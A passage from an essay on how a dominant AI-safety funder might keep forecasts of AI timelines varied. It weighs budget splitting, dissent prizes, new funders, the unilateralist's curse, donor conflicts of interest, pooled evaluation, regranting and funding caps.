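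Models of how opinions spread give some support for squaring the share of influence. *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (Tian, Wang and Bullo, 2022) models people who start with independent, unbiased estimates and then repeatedly average one another's. The variance of the group's final estimate is the sum of the variances of the members' first estimates, each multiplied by the square of that member's share of influence. If a funder's typical error is ten years and it has 54% of the influence, the field's typical error is at least 5.4 years, however many other forecasters there are. If the funder has 5% of the influence, that minimum falls to about six months.

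In this model, the gap between large and small funders is even wider than 18 to 1. If a funder is one of 21 equally accurate forecasters, its ideal share of influence is 1/21, or just under 5%. A funder with 80% of the influence should therefore want to give most of it away, while one with 5% would gain nothing by giving up a percentage point.

Jackson and Golub (2020), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, prove that as a society grows, everyone's opinion converges on the truth if and only if the most influential member's influence shrinks towards zero. In their model, a member's influence depends on how much other influential members trust them, so a funder's share of the money may be a poor guide to its share of influence. A funder with 10% of the money could have most of the influence if the field's best-known researchers followed its lead.

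These models are about opinions, and nobody seems to have measured how a funder's influence on a field rises with its share of the money. Coefficient Giving would be a good case to study because its share varies widely between causes. Lewars calls it the only funder of note for groups that promote effective giving, whereas in global health the Gates Foundation gives over eight times as much as it does. A survey could compare how closely grantees in each cause share its views.

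The square probably exaggerates the harm to beliefs. *Finite-time influence systems and the Wisdom of Crowd effect* (2019) describes earlier work by Jadbabaie and colleagues in which a steady flow of new information overcomes the influence of any one member of a reasonably connected group. AI forecasters constantly receive new information. But a research group that closed three years ago won't reopen because of a surprising benchmark result, so influence over which organisations survive may do more lasting damage than influence over beliefs.

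### What it costs to keep a rival alive

A funder's size can also matter again when a project needs a minimum sum. Suppose a research group with an unfashionable forecast needs $5 million a year and would lose its best people with any less. One donor's $10,000 would achieve almost nothing by itself, and it would take 500 such donors acting together to save the group. A funder with $1 billion could save it alone with 0.5% of its budget.

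However, this reason depends on the size of a funder's budget and has little to do with its share of the field. AISTOF expects to give about $40 million in 2026 and could support the same group with about $5 million. Once any funder has paid the minimum, more money does much less to help the group survive. So a dominant funder with this motive should fund a few groups adequately and would have no reason to divide its budget in proportion to its credences.

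The funder would also have to be patient. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* contrasts two ways of funding variety. DARPA, an American military research agency, starts several approaches to a problem and then cuts all but the winners. The paper recommends that funders keep supporting alternatives so that these can challenge the leading view later. DARPA's method suits problems where results come quickly. A group preparing for AI in 2045 can't show by 2028 that it was right, so a funder that judged it on early results would close it before its forecast could be tested.

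Large budgets also benefit more from good advice. In the earlier example, spending $10 million of a $100 million budget on long-timeline groups cost 33 units of good, and was worthwhile if they had about a 12% chance of making the funder change course a year sooner when AI came late. If the same groups advise a funder with $1 billion, success redirects $990 million instead of $90 million, and a chance of about 1% is enough:

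33 / (0.30 × 9,900) ≈ 0.01

Persuading a funder with $20 million to split its budget would redirect only $10 million, so the benefit wouldn't cover the cost even if success were certain. A billion-dollar organisation may be harder to persuade than a small one, but probably not ten times harder.

This is a better argument for splitting than the squared harm because it doesn't depend on guessing how much a field loses from uniformity. But it would apply equally to a funder with $1 billion in a $100 billion field, which nobody would call dominant. Smaller funders could use the groups' findings for free, so the largest funder has the most reason to pay.

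Lewars seems to be the only person who has published size thresholds for diversification. He thinks it becomes defensible once a fund gives hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and essential once it gives billions. He says this isn't a developed model, and he is thinking of money going to other grantmakers. Still, as the argument from good advice would suggest, he states his thresholds in dollars rather than shares.

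### Objections to funding rival forecasts

The objection that a funder shouldn't pay for work it thinks rests on a mistake isn't very persuasive at a 70% credence, because the funder itself gives the rival forecast a 30% chance, and a grant needn't be an endorsement. The objection gets stronger as the funder gets more confident. With a 98% credence in early AI, r falls from 0.57 to 0.12 in the invented example. To justify splitting its budget, a funder with 54% of the money would then need to believe that complete uniformity would prevent 81% of the good the field could do. It should probably fund only the forecast it favours, and rely on other people to disagree.

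A funder that chooses its own critics may choose tame ones, even in good faith. Staff tend to recognise a good argument when it resembles their own, so they may fund people who disagree about a forecast's date but share every assumption behind it. Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI show that a funder can do better, since MIRI wasn't tame and Open Philanthropy's reviewers didn't rate it highly. A funder can also pick at random among the proposals its staff can't judge, as in Avin's simulations, or let outsiders choose. But it still has to decide which outsiders to trust, and it will probably trust people who think somewhat as it does.

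Small grants to rivals could even make a monoculture harder to notice. The funder can point to its critics as proof of an open debate, while the critics have too little money to do serious work and a strong incentive to soften their criticism. A rival that gets nearly all its income from the funder it is meant to check fails Lewars's test like any other grantee. Longer grants would help, as would conditions that bring in other donors. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund began offering part of its money as pledges to match outside donations, partly to make recipients more independent, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Matching pledges made up $1.39 million of the $1.61 million it recommended for MIRI. At a one-to-one rate, MIRI would have to raise $1.39 million elsewhere to receive the full pledge.

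A harder objection is that influence gives a funder a reason to get its forecast right, but no reason to spread a forecast it considers worse. The opinion models support this. Tian and colleagues prove that a group does best when each member's influence is proportional to their accuracy, defined as one divided by the variance of their estimate. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (2013) notes in a footnote that a dominant member does no harm if extremely well informed.

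If the rest of the field consists of 20 independent forecasters, a funder's typical error would have to be about a fifth of theirs to justify giving it 54% of the influence. That seems too much to expect of anyone. But if the other forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, they are worth only about three independent forecasts however many there are, and the funder's typical error needs to be only about half of theirs. A well-staffed funder might manage that, provided it isn't making the same mistakes as everyone else.

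However, the funder can't check whether it has succeeded until AI arrives. Cotra's report was a serious attempt and still contained a large error. Someone who accepts this objection should therefore still want to pay for rival forecasting, though not necessarily for rival bets, such as teaching high-school students about AI safety.

The last objection is that short-timeline work may be worth more however likely the funder thinks early AI is. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to prepare, so each of them may matter more, and what they produce may still be useful if AI comes late. If short-timeline work in the invented example did 13 units of good when AI came late, instead of 2, it would do more good than long-timeline work in both cases, and the forecast wouldn't affect the choice. But Forethought argues that money has more leverage when AI arrives later, so a funder shouldn't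 assume that short-timeline work is always better. A funder who does believe this can still keep a variety of views in the field by hiring people with long timelines to do short-timeline work.

### What one funder can do without rival bets

A funder could try to limit its influence more easily by keeping its forecast private, as Open Philanthropy's staff sometimes did. At best this reduces deference, because the funder still selects grantees based on its forecast, and others can infer that forecast from the list of grants.

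Publishing the reasoning behind a forecast lets outsiders check it and find mistakes, but a detailed public argument also attracts followers. In September 2022 Nick Beckstead of the FTX Future Fund explained why he gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043. He drew heavily on Open Philanthropy's reports by Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson, saying that he thought they were great work and knew them well. FTX's money was separate from Open Philanthropy's, yet the two funders' forecasts relied on some of the same documents.

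Open Philanthropy had also published outside experts' reviews of several of these reports, and some were critical. One economist said the probability of explosive economic growth was "Like 0% low". A commenter on Beckstead's post complained that such reviews had changed nobody's mind at either funder, and that experts would be more willing to criticise if they knew why the reviews had had no effect. Tom Davidson, who wrote the reports on growth and on AGI priors, replied that the reviews were more positive than the commenter implied, and that he had published responses explaining why he still disagreed. Publishing the reviews and responses let readers judge for themselves, but the funder could still ignore the critics.

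A funder can also help by publishing the limits of its knowledge. In *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019), Open Philanthropy warned that individual donors sometimes seemed to think it had investigated certain organisations more deeply than it had. A donor who read this would have less reason to defer to it.

Delegating grants goes further, because it can change who gets the money. Open Philanthropy tried two versions. Its *Centre for Effective Altruism — New Discretionary Fund* (2018) describes a $5 million grant for Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, to give away as he saw fit. The possible uses included studies of when transformative AI might arrive. Open Philanthropy hypothesized that he would spend his first $5 million better than it would spend its last. Its reasons did not include independence of view, and Shulman already advised it regularly,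 so his choices probably weren't very different from its own.

The committee, which Open Philanthropy set up for some of its largest grantees, combined staff with trusted outside advisers. Each member proposed a division of a fixed budget, and Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals. The committee's combined judgements set MIRI's largest Open Philanthropy grant. Averaging protects minority views in a way that voting doesn't. If one member of five wants to give a rival school $5 million and the others want to give it nothing, the school gets $1 million under averaging but nothing under a majority vote. But Open Philanthropy called the members "a small set of close-in people", and it replaced the committee with ordinary grantmaking teams in February 2022.

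The Survival and Flourishing Fund delegates more widely. Twelve recommenders, divided into three tracks, advised Jaan Tallinn on about $34 million in 2025. The Main Track recommended $12,000 for PIBBSS, a research organisation, while the Freedom Track recommended just over $1 million. The Main Track recommended $46,000 for MIRI and the Freedom Track $1.56 million, although two of the six Main Track recommenders lead MIRI and presumably took no part in that decision. A single panel that thought like the Main Track might have recommended very little for both organisations.

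According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026), the two special tracks, which began in 2024, focus on freedom and fairness. Tallinn let the process depart from its plan, and the Freedom Track recommended $14 million in total when the fund had expected $2–4 million. He still decided how far to defer to each recommender and could adjust the final amounts. A funder could use the same design for timelines, with one panel that expects AI by 2030 and another that doesn't, but nobody appears to have tried it.

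### Two prizes for dissent

A funder can also pay people to change its mind. In September 2022, the FTX Future Fund published its credences and offered $500,000 for any analysis that moved them past certain thresholds, and $1.5 million for larger changes.

| Claim | Credence | Thresholds for $500,000 | Thresholds for $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
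| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI comes by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |

Beckstead said that better answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. He also anticipated the worry that people who had spent tens of millions on AI safety might not admit to a mistake. A panel of superforecasters would independently review popular entries, and if it thought the fund had wrongly denied someone a prize, the fund would pay that person a smaller one. He added that the fund was judging the entries to learn, and did not intend others to treat its judgement as authoritative.

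Commenters found several flaws in the contest's design. If two essays each moved the fund's credence halfway to a prize threshold, the second might win the whole prize, or neither might win anything. Someone with evidence on both sides had a reason to present only one side. The fund didn't promise to read every entry and would rely partly on people it trusted to point out good ones, which favoured writers those people already knew. The largest prizes were for changing the fund's probabilities, so a critic who accepted its timeline but thought it was making the wrong grants could not win one. The contest therefore tested the fund's credences much more than its grants.

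FTX collapsed in November, before the contest's deadline. Beckstead resigned and warned that the fund would very probably never pay the prizes. The contest therefore did not change the fund's grants, but it produced essays, and Open Philanthropy (2022) announced a replacement contest so that the effort would not go to waste. One entry from October 2022, *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, later won $25,000 in Open Philanthropy's contest.

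*Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) announced a contest that offered much less money, $225,000 in total, but fixed some of the problems. Staff would screen every entry without knowing who wrote it. An essay could win by clarifying a concept or identifying what people disagreed about, even if it changed nobody's estimate. The *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* rules also kept the judges anonymous, so that entrants wouldn't aim at one person's beliefs, and gave the judges' credences only as ranges.

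The judges' estimates for AGI by 2043 ran from about 10% to about 45%, the same two thresholds at which FTX would have paid $500,000. The change of mind FTX was willing to pay for was therefore no bigger than the existing disagreement among one funder's staff. This is good evidence against a uniform view inside Open Philanthropy, though it doesn't show that its grants were equally varied.

The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, stressed that the judges didn't endorse everything in the six winning essays and had sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. Judging by the titles, only one winning essay was mainly about when AI would arrive, and the other five were about how dangerous it would be. The essay on timing argued from interest rates that financial markets didn't expect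 transformative AI within 30 years.

When a reader asked what the contest had changed, Schukraft replied that the winning entries hadn't collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". He said the contest had asked for the best challenges to Open Philanthropy's worldview, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges. That explains only part of the pattern, because an entry arguing that AI was nearer or more dangerous than the judges thought would also have challenged their views. The EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists a November 2022 essay that argued for shorter timelines than the biological anchors report. It is not among Open Philanthropy's winners, though its author may not have entered it.

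Some readers also took the prizes as a forecast, which Schukraft had tried to prevent. The announcement explicitly warned against reading the winners as Open Philanthropy's settled views, and the judges had barely changed their minds. Under the forum copy, one reader was "really quite upset" because the organisation seemed to be treating AI as less urgent at the worst possible time. Another had the same impression but assumed it came only from unfortunate presentation.

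Separately from the contest's main prizes, Open Philanthropy awarded $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute, an independent organisation, for a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and experts estimated the risk of various catastrophes. It called the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI. Open Philanthropy hadn't funded the tournament, but in December 2022 it had recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's later research. A $50,000 first prize pays a writer for an argument that may already be half finished, while about $2 million a year lets an organisation hire people, gather new evidence and continue to disagree after the contest ends.

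## Creating more independent funders instead

If large funders disagreed about when AI will arrive, none of them would need to pay for work it doubts. Suppose the hypothetical $100 million from the start of the argument were split between two funders, one with a 70% credence in early AI and the other with 30%. The sceptical funder would estimate that a million dollars does 4.4 units of good on short-timeline work and 8.7 on long-timeline work. Each funder would spend all its money on the work it thinks does more good, so the field would get both kinds of work and neither funder would think it had given anything up.

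Lewars argued for more funders in July 2026. He asked donors to imagine two versions of 2027, one in which Coefficient Giving has doubled in size and one in which there are two Coefficient Givings, each as big as the current one. He preferred the second. Lewars advises donors, so he would probably gain if they agreed.

### What a second large funder would change

With a second funder of similar size, one programme officer's refusal would no longer decide whether an organisation survives, and the second funder could notice what Coefficient Giving had missed. Lewars wants peers who can "take the opposite side of 60:40 calls". Timelines are a good example, because a funder that is 60% sure of early AI and spends accordingly leaves the 40% chance of later AI uncovered.

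He also worries that a scandal or a fall in one fortune could interrupt most of the field's grants at once. Splitting the budget between forecasts would not protect against this, because the bets on early and late forecasts would lose their funding at the same time.

He also complains that no funder is good at grants of every size. A $100 million grant and a $100,000 one need different deadlines, checks and tolerance for failure. He would like small funders to start organisations, medium-sized ones to help them grow and the largest to take over the best. His evidence is that small global health charities report long waits for decisions from the grantmaker GiveWell. The complaint applies less to AI safety, which already has several sources of quick small grants.

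Lewars's last point is that the largest funder influences which causes and organisations anyone evaluates at all, because smaller funders tend to follow its assessments. This matters more when grantmakers propose projects themselves. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* describes "active grantmaking", in which a grantmaker designs a new organisation and looks for people to found it. A grantmaker who expects AI in 2029 is unlikely to design an organisation that won't be useful until 2035. If a dominant funder sets money aside for long-timeline work but waits for applications, it may not receive any.

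Lewars doesn't want Coefficient Giving to shrink, and some of its staff have wanted other funders to join it. Muehlhauser, for example, hoped in 2024 for several funders of AI work as large as Good Ventures, with different strategies. It is harder to know whether anyone can build such funders well and soon enough.

### The people and time a new funder needs

Experienced grantmakers are scarce. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its spending, though he also found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding. The technical team has since tripled in size, and its grants have more than tripled. Coefficient Giving, which was recruiting at the time, judged that each dollar did about as much good as before.

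Lewars accepts that new foundations may hire people away from existing ones. If three grantmakers leave Coefficient Giving to start a rival, the field gains no grantmakers and probably makes fewer grants while they set up. But he argues that one organisation can grow only so fast, and doubts that any large one can more than double its giving in a year. Coefficient Giving expected to slightly more than double its AI safety giving in 2026, so the limit isn't strict, but the sums that may arrive from AI companies are many times larger.

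Lewars also concedes that new funders will choose worse grants at first, but he sees this as a short-term loss in exchange for a long-term gain. The value of that trade depends on when AI arrives. Suppose a new funder does 60% as much good per dollar as Coefficient Giving in its first year, 80% in its second and 100% in its third, then 120% from the fourth year on because it finds projects that Coefficient Giving overlooks. It would make up for its early losses only at the end of the sixth year. A donor who expects AI by 2030 should probably use an existing funder. A donor who expects it in 2045 has much more reason to start a new one, which would also add variety, since that forecast has fewer backers. Lewars's compromise is to enlarge funders that already give away tens of millions of dollars a year.

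Having more funders also leads to duplicated work. They investigate the same applicants, and two of them may each give a large grant to an organisation that needed only one. These drawbacks are small if the alternative is that nobody funds a whole line of work.

A more serious objection is that new funders will hire people with the same views as the old ones. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, the blogger thezvi expects new donors by default to give a lot of money to big regranting organisations that "make correlated mistakes". thezvi has evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) four times. After the first, in 2021, thezvi reported that effective altruism had largely captured the round, even though SFF has no official connection with the movement. Most of the money went to organisations with the movement's branding in the titles of their applications.

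Lewars answers that plenty of able people work outside effective altruism, and mentions the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs. That is a good answer for global health, but it helps less with AI timelines, where a new funder would need people who know the subject well and have reached a different conclusion. Even in global health, adding another funder doesn't guarantee an independent opinion. Coefficient Giving has passed about $1 billion to GiveWell to distribute, and Lewars says GiveWell could be considered an extension of Coefficient Giving.

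### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several people who all want to do good and can each start the same project alone. If everyone acts on their own judgement, the project will go ahead more often than it should, because one person who overrates it is enough to start it. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem in auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

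Suppose that each funder independently has a 10% chance of wrongly backing a harmful project. A single funder makes the mistake 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of five funders makes it is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

With fifteen funders, the figure is 79%. Lewars calls this objection "real and serious", particularly in AI safety, but expects fewer than fifteen new funders of any size.

The same arithmetic helps good projects that most funders fail to appreciate. Suppose each funder has a 30% chance of recognising such a project's merit. The table shows how often each kind of project would be funded under four rules.

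| Rule | Harmful project | Good but unusual project |
|---|---|---|
| One funder decides | 10% | 30% |
| Any one of five can fund it | 41% | 83% |
| Two of five must agree | 8% | 47% |
| Three of five must agree | 1% | 16% |

If good and harmful projects are equally common, five funders acting alone do better than one unless a harmful project does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a good project does good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone in general. For most bets on timelines, the worst outcome is that the funder wastes its own money, for example if AI arrives before a course for high-school students can produce any researchers. The unilateralist's curse is more relevant to projects that could hurt everyone, such as research that speeds up dangerous AI or a clumsy campaign that turns politicians against the whole field.

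Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone when others with the same aims disagree, and offer three models for applying it. Lewars points out that their remedies do not include giving one person every decision. Requiring two funders to agree does better than a single funder in both columns of the table. Requiring a majority nearly eliminates the chance that the harmful project is funded, but it also gives an unusual project a worse chance than a single funder would.

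Funders can also correct for the curse without any formal rule. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* disputes the common belief that the curse affects any group of agents, however well they reason. Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or harmful, and one funder likes it. With the chances above, the odds that it is good are 30 to 10, a 75% probability. The funder then learns that four others examined the project separately and said no. Each refusal multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.9, so the four together bring the probability down to 52%. The funder might still go ahead if the possible harm is small, but it now knows how much the decision depends on its own judgement.

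This works only if the funders reach their verdicts independently. If a second funder agrees because it trusts the first, requiring two approvals gives no protection, and the chance of funding the harmful project goes back up to 41%. If four funders say no because the largest one did, all five refusals reflect a single judgment. Funders should write down their verdicts before discussing them. Even then, years of discussion will probably make them think more alike, and the neglected project will have fewer independent chances of finding a backer.

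### Whether AI company staff hold different forecasts

Most of the money for new large funders would come from people who work at AI companies, especially Anthropic. These people probably expect advanced AI soon. Someone who thinks it is decades away has less reason to join a company built around the dangers of creating it, and Lewars says that many people in and around the leading companies have very short timelines. Pollard quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who thinks the "extreme peril" and promise of AI should spur these donors to act more urgently than earlier donors did.

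Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, but the company now has more than 5,000 people and has struggled at times to keep its original culture, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). The later arrivals may have more varied views. Early employees usually own the most stock, though, so the largest gifts would still tend to come from people who already knew the field's existing funders and researchers.

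Many of those researchers have meanwhile turned against the company. More than 100 protesters stood outside its headquarters on the day it listed, demanding a ban on AI systems that build more powerful ones. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic in September over safety. But the two sides disagree mainly about what to do. People who want an urgent ban on self-improving AI presumably think it could arrive soon, as many Anthropic employees do, so a donor and a protester could fund opposing campaigns based on the same forecast.

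A field can gain funders and still become less varied. Suppose it spends $2 billion a year, 60% of it on early AI, and new donors add $1 billion, 90% of it on early AI. No funder is as dominant as before, yet the share of money on early AI rises to 70%. The budget for long-timeline work grows from $800 million to $900 million, but the budget for early AI grows by 75%. Over several years, this difference in growth would affect who works in the field in much the same way as a dominant funder's preference.

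Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) raises a similar worry, that one worldview will become more prominent if Anthropic's staff give to groups whose members already share it.

### Conflicts of interest

Donors who own shares in an AI company may also prefer safety work that suits the company. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the latest revision of its safety policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofit that might review the company's safety claims. The policy bars outside reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic. According to Transformer, groups that want to halt AI development, including MIRI, are unlikely to get much of the employees' money, while groups whose evaluations or research make the company look responsible could get a lot.

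Bak-Coleman (2026) is more severe in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. He traced the money and careers linking AI companies, effective altruist charities and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that calls for independent testing of AI. For example, Page Hedley worked at OpenAI and at the funder Longview before co-founding Guidelight, which sets safety standards for AI companies. Bak-Coleman borrows a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. He thinks most people would trust assessments of oil companies materially less if the companies' investors paid for the groups monitoring them.

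He anticipates the reply that some investors have moved their shares into charities and some former employees have sold theirs. He answers that he objects to the structure, whatever the people in it intend, and that the public has to be able to trust the evaluators. The objection is reasonable, but financial links of this kind can't show whether money changed any evaluation.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about joining Anthropic argued that people who influence risk assessment at AI companies should ideally not own shares in them. An Anthropic employee with equity replied that owning it didn't affect their decisions much and that directing the money to good ends was worth the conflict. A promise to give everything away would only partly solve the problem, because it removes the hope of getting rich, but a donor who plans to give away $100 million of stock can still give twice as much if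 the price doubles.

Some recipients have tried to protect their independence by refusing certain donations. METR told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that it has turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI takes money from AI companies. MIRI, FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety had no published policy on gifts from those companies' employees.

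Some evidence also counts against complete capture. Moskovitz gave money to MIRI despite his early investment in Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed a statement accusing the company of racing to build the technology it warns about. The centre had earlier received money from SFF, whose main donor, Tallinn, also invested in Anthropic. Steven Adler, who co-founded Guidelight with Hedley, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed". These groups evidently feel free to attack Anthropic. But most of the expected money hasn't arrived yet, and they may find it harder to speak out once they depend on it.

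An EA Forum user has suggested a way to check within five years whether employees' money is capturing the field. If it is, organisations that recommend binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than the field as a whole. The same comparison would work for organisations that prepare for late AI.

### Pooling evaluations

The S-process, short for "simulation process", lets several funders share the work of evaluating applicants while each keeps control of its own money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) used it that year with six evaluators and two funders, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Each evaluator estimates how much good another dollar would do at each applicant, given the funding the applicant already has. Software then goes through the evaluators in turn, assigning money to the applicant each one values most at that point.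 Funders can see how the allocation would change if they relied more on one evaluator than another.

In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) opens a version of this process to many funders. They can follow evaluators, pick projects themselves or do both. If two of them like the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets, so the project isn't funded twice. Suppose a funder with $3 million would give a project up to $100,000, and one with $1 million would give it up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 three to one, and the smaller funder pays the last $50,000 alone, so each pays $75,000.

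This is a neat solution to duplicated work, but it doesn't remove the unilateralist's curse. Funders and evaluators can criticise one another's choices but can't block them, so an unpopular forecast or a harmful project needs only one backer.

Some features of the design could make the participants think more alike. Everyone can see the evaluators' rankings by default. Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, or $100,000 on $5 million, which gives them a reason to appeal to funders. Habryka selects all the evaluators except those whom funders bring. A funder with an unusual forecast can therefore at least bring an evaluator who shares it.

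Evaluators also have little time. In SFF's 2026 round, thezvi and the other evaluators faced over 200 applications after an initial filter and were supposed to spend 30 hours on them, or about nine minutes each. thezvi spent longer, sometimes several times as long in past rounds, but thought the process was clearly breaking down. An evaluator with nine minutes will probably rely on reputation and familiar ideas. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise, which should help, but a proposal designed for late AI could go unread if none of the experts takes late AI seriously.

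Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million, or about 1% of what Manifund's thirteen funders planned to give in 2026. One round of that size can't show whether pooling makes grants more varied.

### Regranting, public records and caps

In regranting, a funder gives someone else a budget to distribute. This can produce variety if the regranters disagree. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes a grantmaker's decision to fund only work that might delay or avert a superintelligence with the wrong goals, or help a safe one come first. Ten grantmakers with different convictions this narrow would fund a wide range of work, but ten who all shared this one would add no variety to the field.

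Regranters' independence also depends on how their budgets are renewed. Lightcone Commons lets a funder appoint people who can make grants immediately. If one of them gives a project $10,000 and the next round supports it, the first $10,000 of that support goes back into the grantmaker's budget. Habryka encourages funders to give bigger budgets to people whose grants later look impactful. This rewards good judgement, but it also rewards guessing what other evaluators will like three months later and works against anyone who funds preparation for AI in 2045.

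Open Philanthropy once took regranting further with its Regranting Challenge. Devex's *Open Philanthropy aims to award $150M in new Regranting Challenge* reports that Berger, now Coefficient Giving's chief executive, was considering repeating the challenge and possibly helping people start new foundations. Such a foundation would be much more independent if it received ten years of funding upfront, with no conditions, than if it had to request its budget each year.

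Public records help funders find gaps. SFF publishes its recommendations, and Manifund lists projects seeking money. But records of past grants can encourage funders to copy each other, and they omit projects that nobody funded. Lightcone Commons imports recent applications from Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, so a proposal that one of them turns down can still reach a funder with a different forecast.

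An organisation can cap the share of its budget that comes from one funder. In 2013 GiveWell decided to ask Good Ventures for no more than 20% of its operating budget. Two years later, GiveWell (2015) kept that limit for its work on top charities but raised it to 50% for the Open Philanthropy Project, which it was running at the time. The project accounted for about half of GiveWell's expenses, so the overall limit rose from 20% to about 35%. Because GiveWell had set the cap itself, it could relax the cap when it became inconvenient.

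Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy was nervous about supplying more than half of a grantee's budget, but it never had a strict cap and sometimes supplied 95%. He thought such dependence was unhealthy because grantees worry about annoying a funder they can't replace. Open Philanthropy sometimes calculated its "fair share" of a budget from its portion of all the money available for that kind of work, which often came to about two thirds.

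A strict cap on one funder's share of an organisation's budget could badly damage grantees. If other donors give an amount *x* and the cap is a fraction *c*, the budget can't exceed *x*/(1 − *c*). For an organisation that gets $8 million from one funder and $2 million from everyone else, a 50% cap would cut the budget from $10 million to $4 million, and a cap of two thirds would cut it to $6 million. Groups with unfashionable forecasts would suffer most, because they have the fewest other donors, so a cap meant to protect independence could make a field more uniform. Matching is gentler because it rewards grantees for finding new support without taking away what they have. Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered to match other donors' money dollar for dollar.

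### When each remedy works better

More funders produce varied forecasts only if the funders disagree. Suppose that five equal funders each have an 80% chance of favouring a forecast of early AI, independently of one another, and that each funds only work suited to the forecast it favours. The chance that all five favour early AI and long-timeline work gets nothing is 33%. With ten funders, the chance falls to 11%. If all the funders take their forecast from the same adviser, the chance is 80% regardless of how many there are. A dominant funder can rule this outcome out by itself by reserving 10% of its budget for long-timeline work, and it can start next month.

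Splitting a budget is therefore the better remedy when time is short or when the likely new donors share the old funder's forecast. It is also the only one of the two remedies that a dominant funder can carry out alone. But grantees who disagree with the funder still depend on it for money.

New funders are better for problems that splitting one funder's budget does not address. They can keep organisations open if the largest funder fails, and they make it safer for grantees to criticise that funder. They can also see merit in projects that the largest funder's staff would never have chosen, and support them with conviction. If Yudkowsky is right that a funder's doubts spoil the work it pays for, a funder that expects AI in 2045 may achieve more with $50 million than one that is only hedging.

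A dominant funder could combine the two by giving part of its budget outright to people with a different forecast. For Coefficient Giving, $50 million would be about 5% of its expected AI safety spending in 2026. It would have to choose people who disagree with it more than Shulman probably did, and let them make grants it would have rejected.
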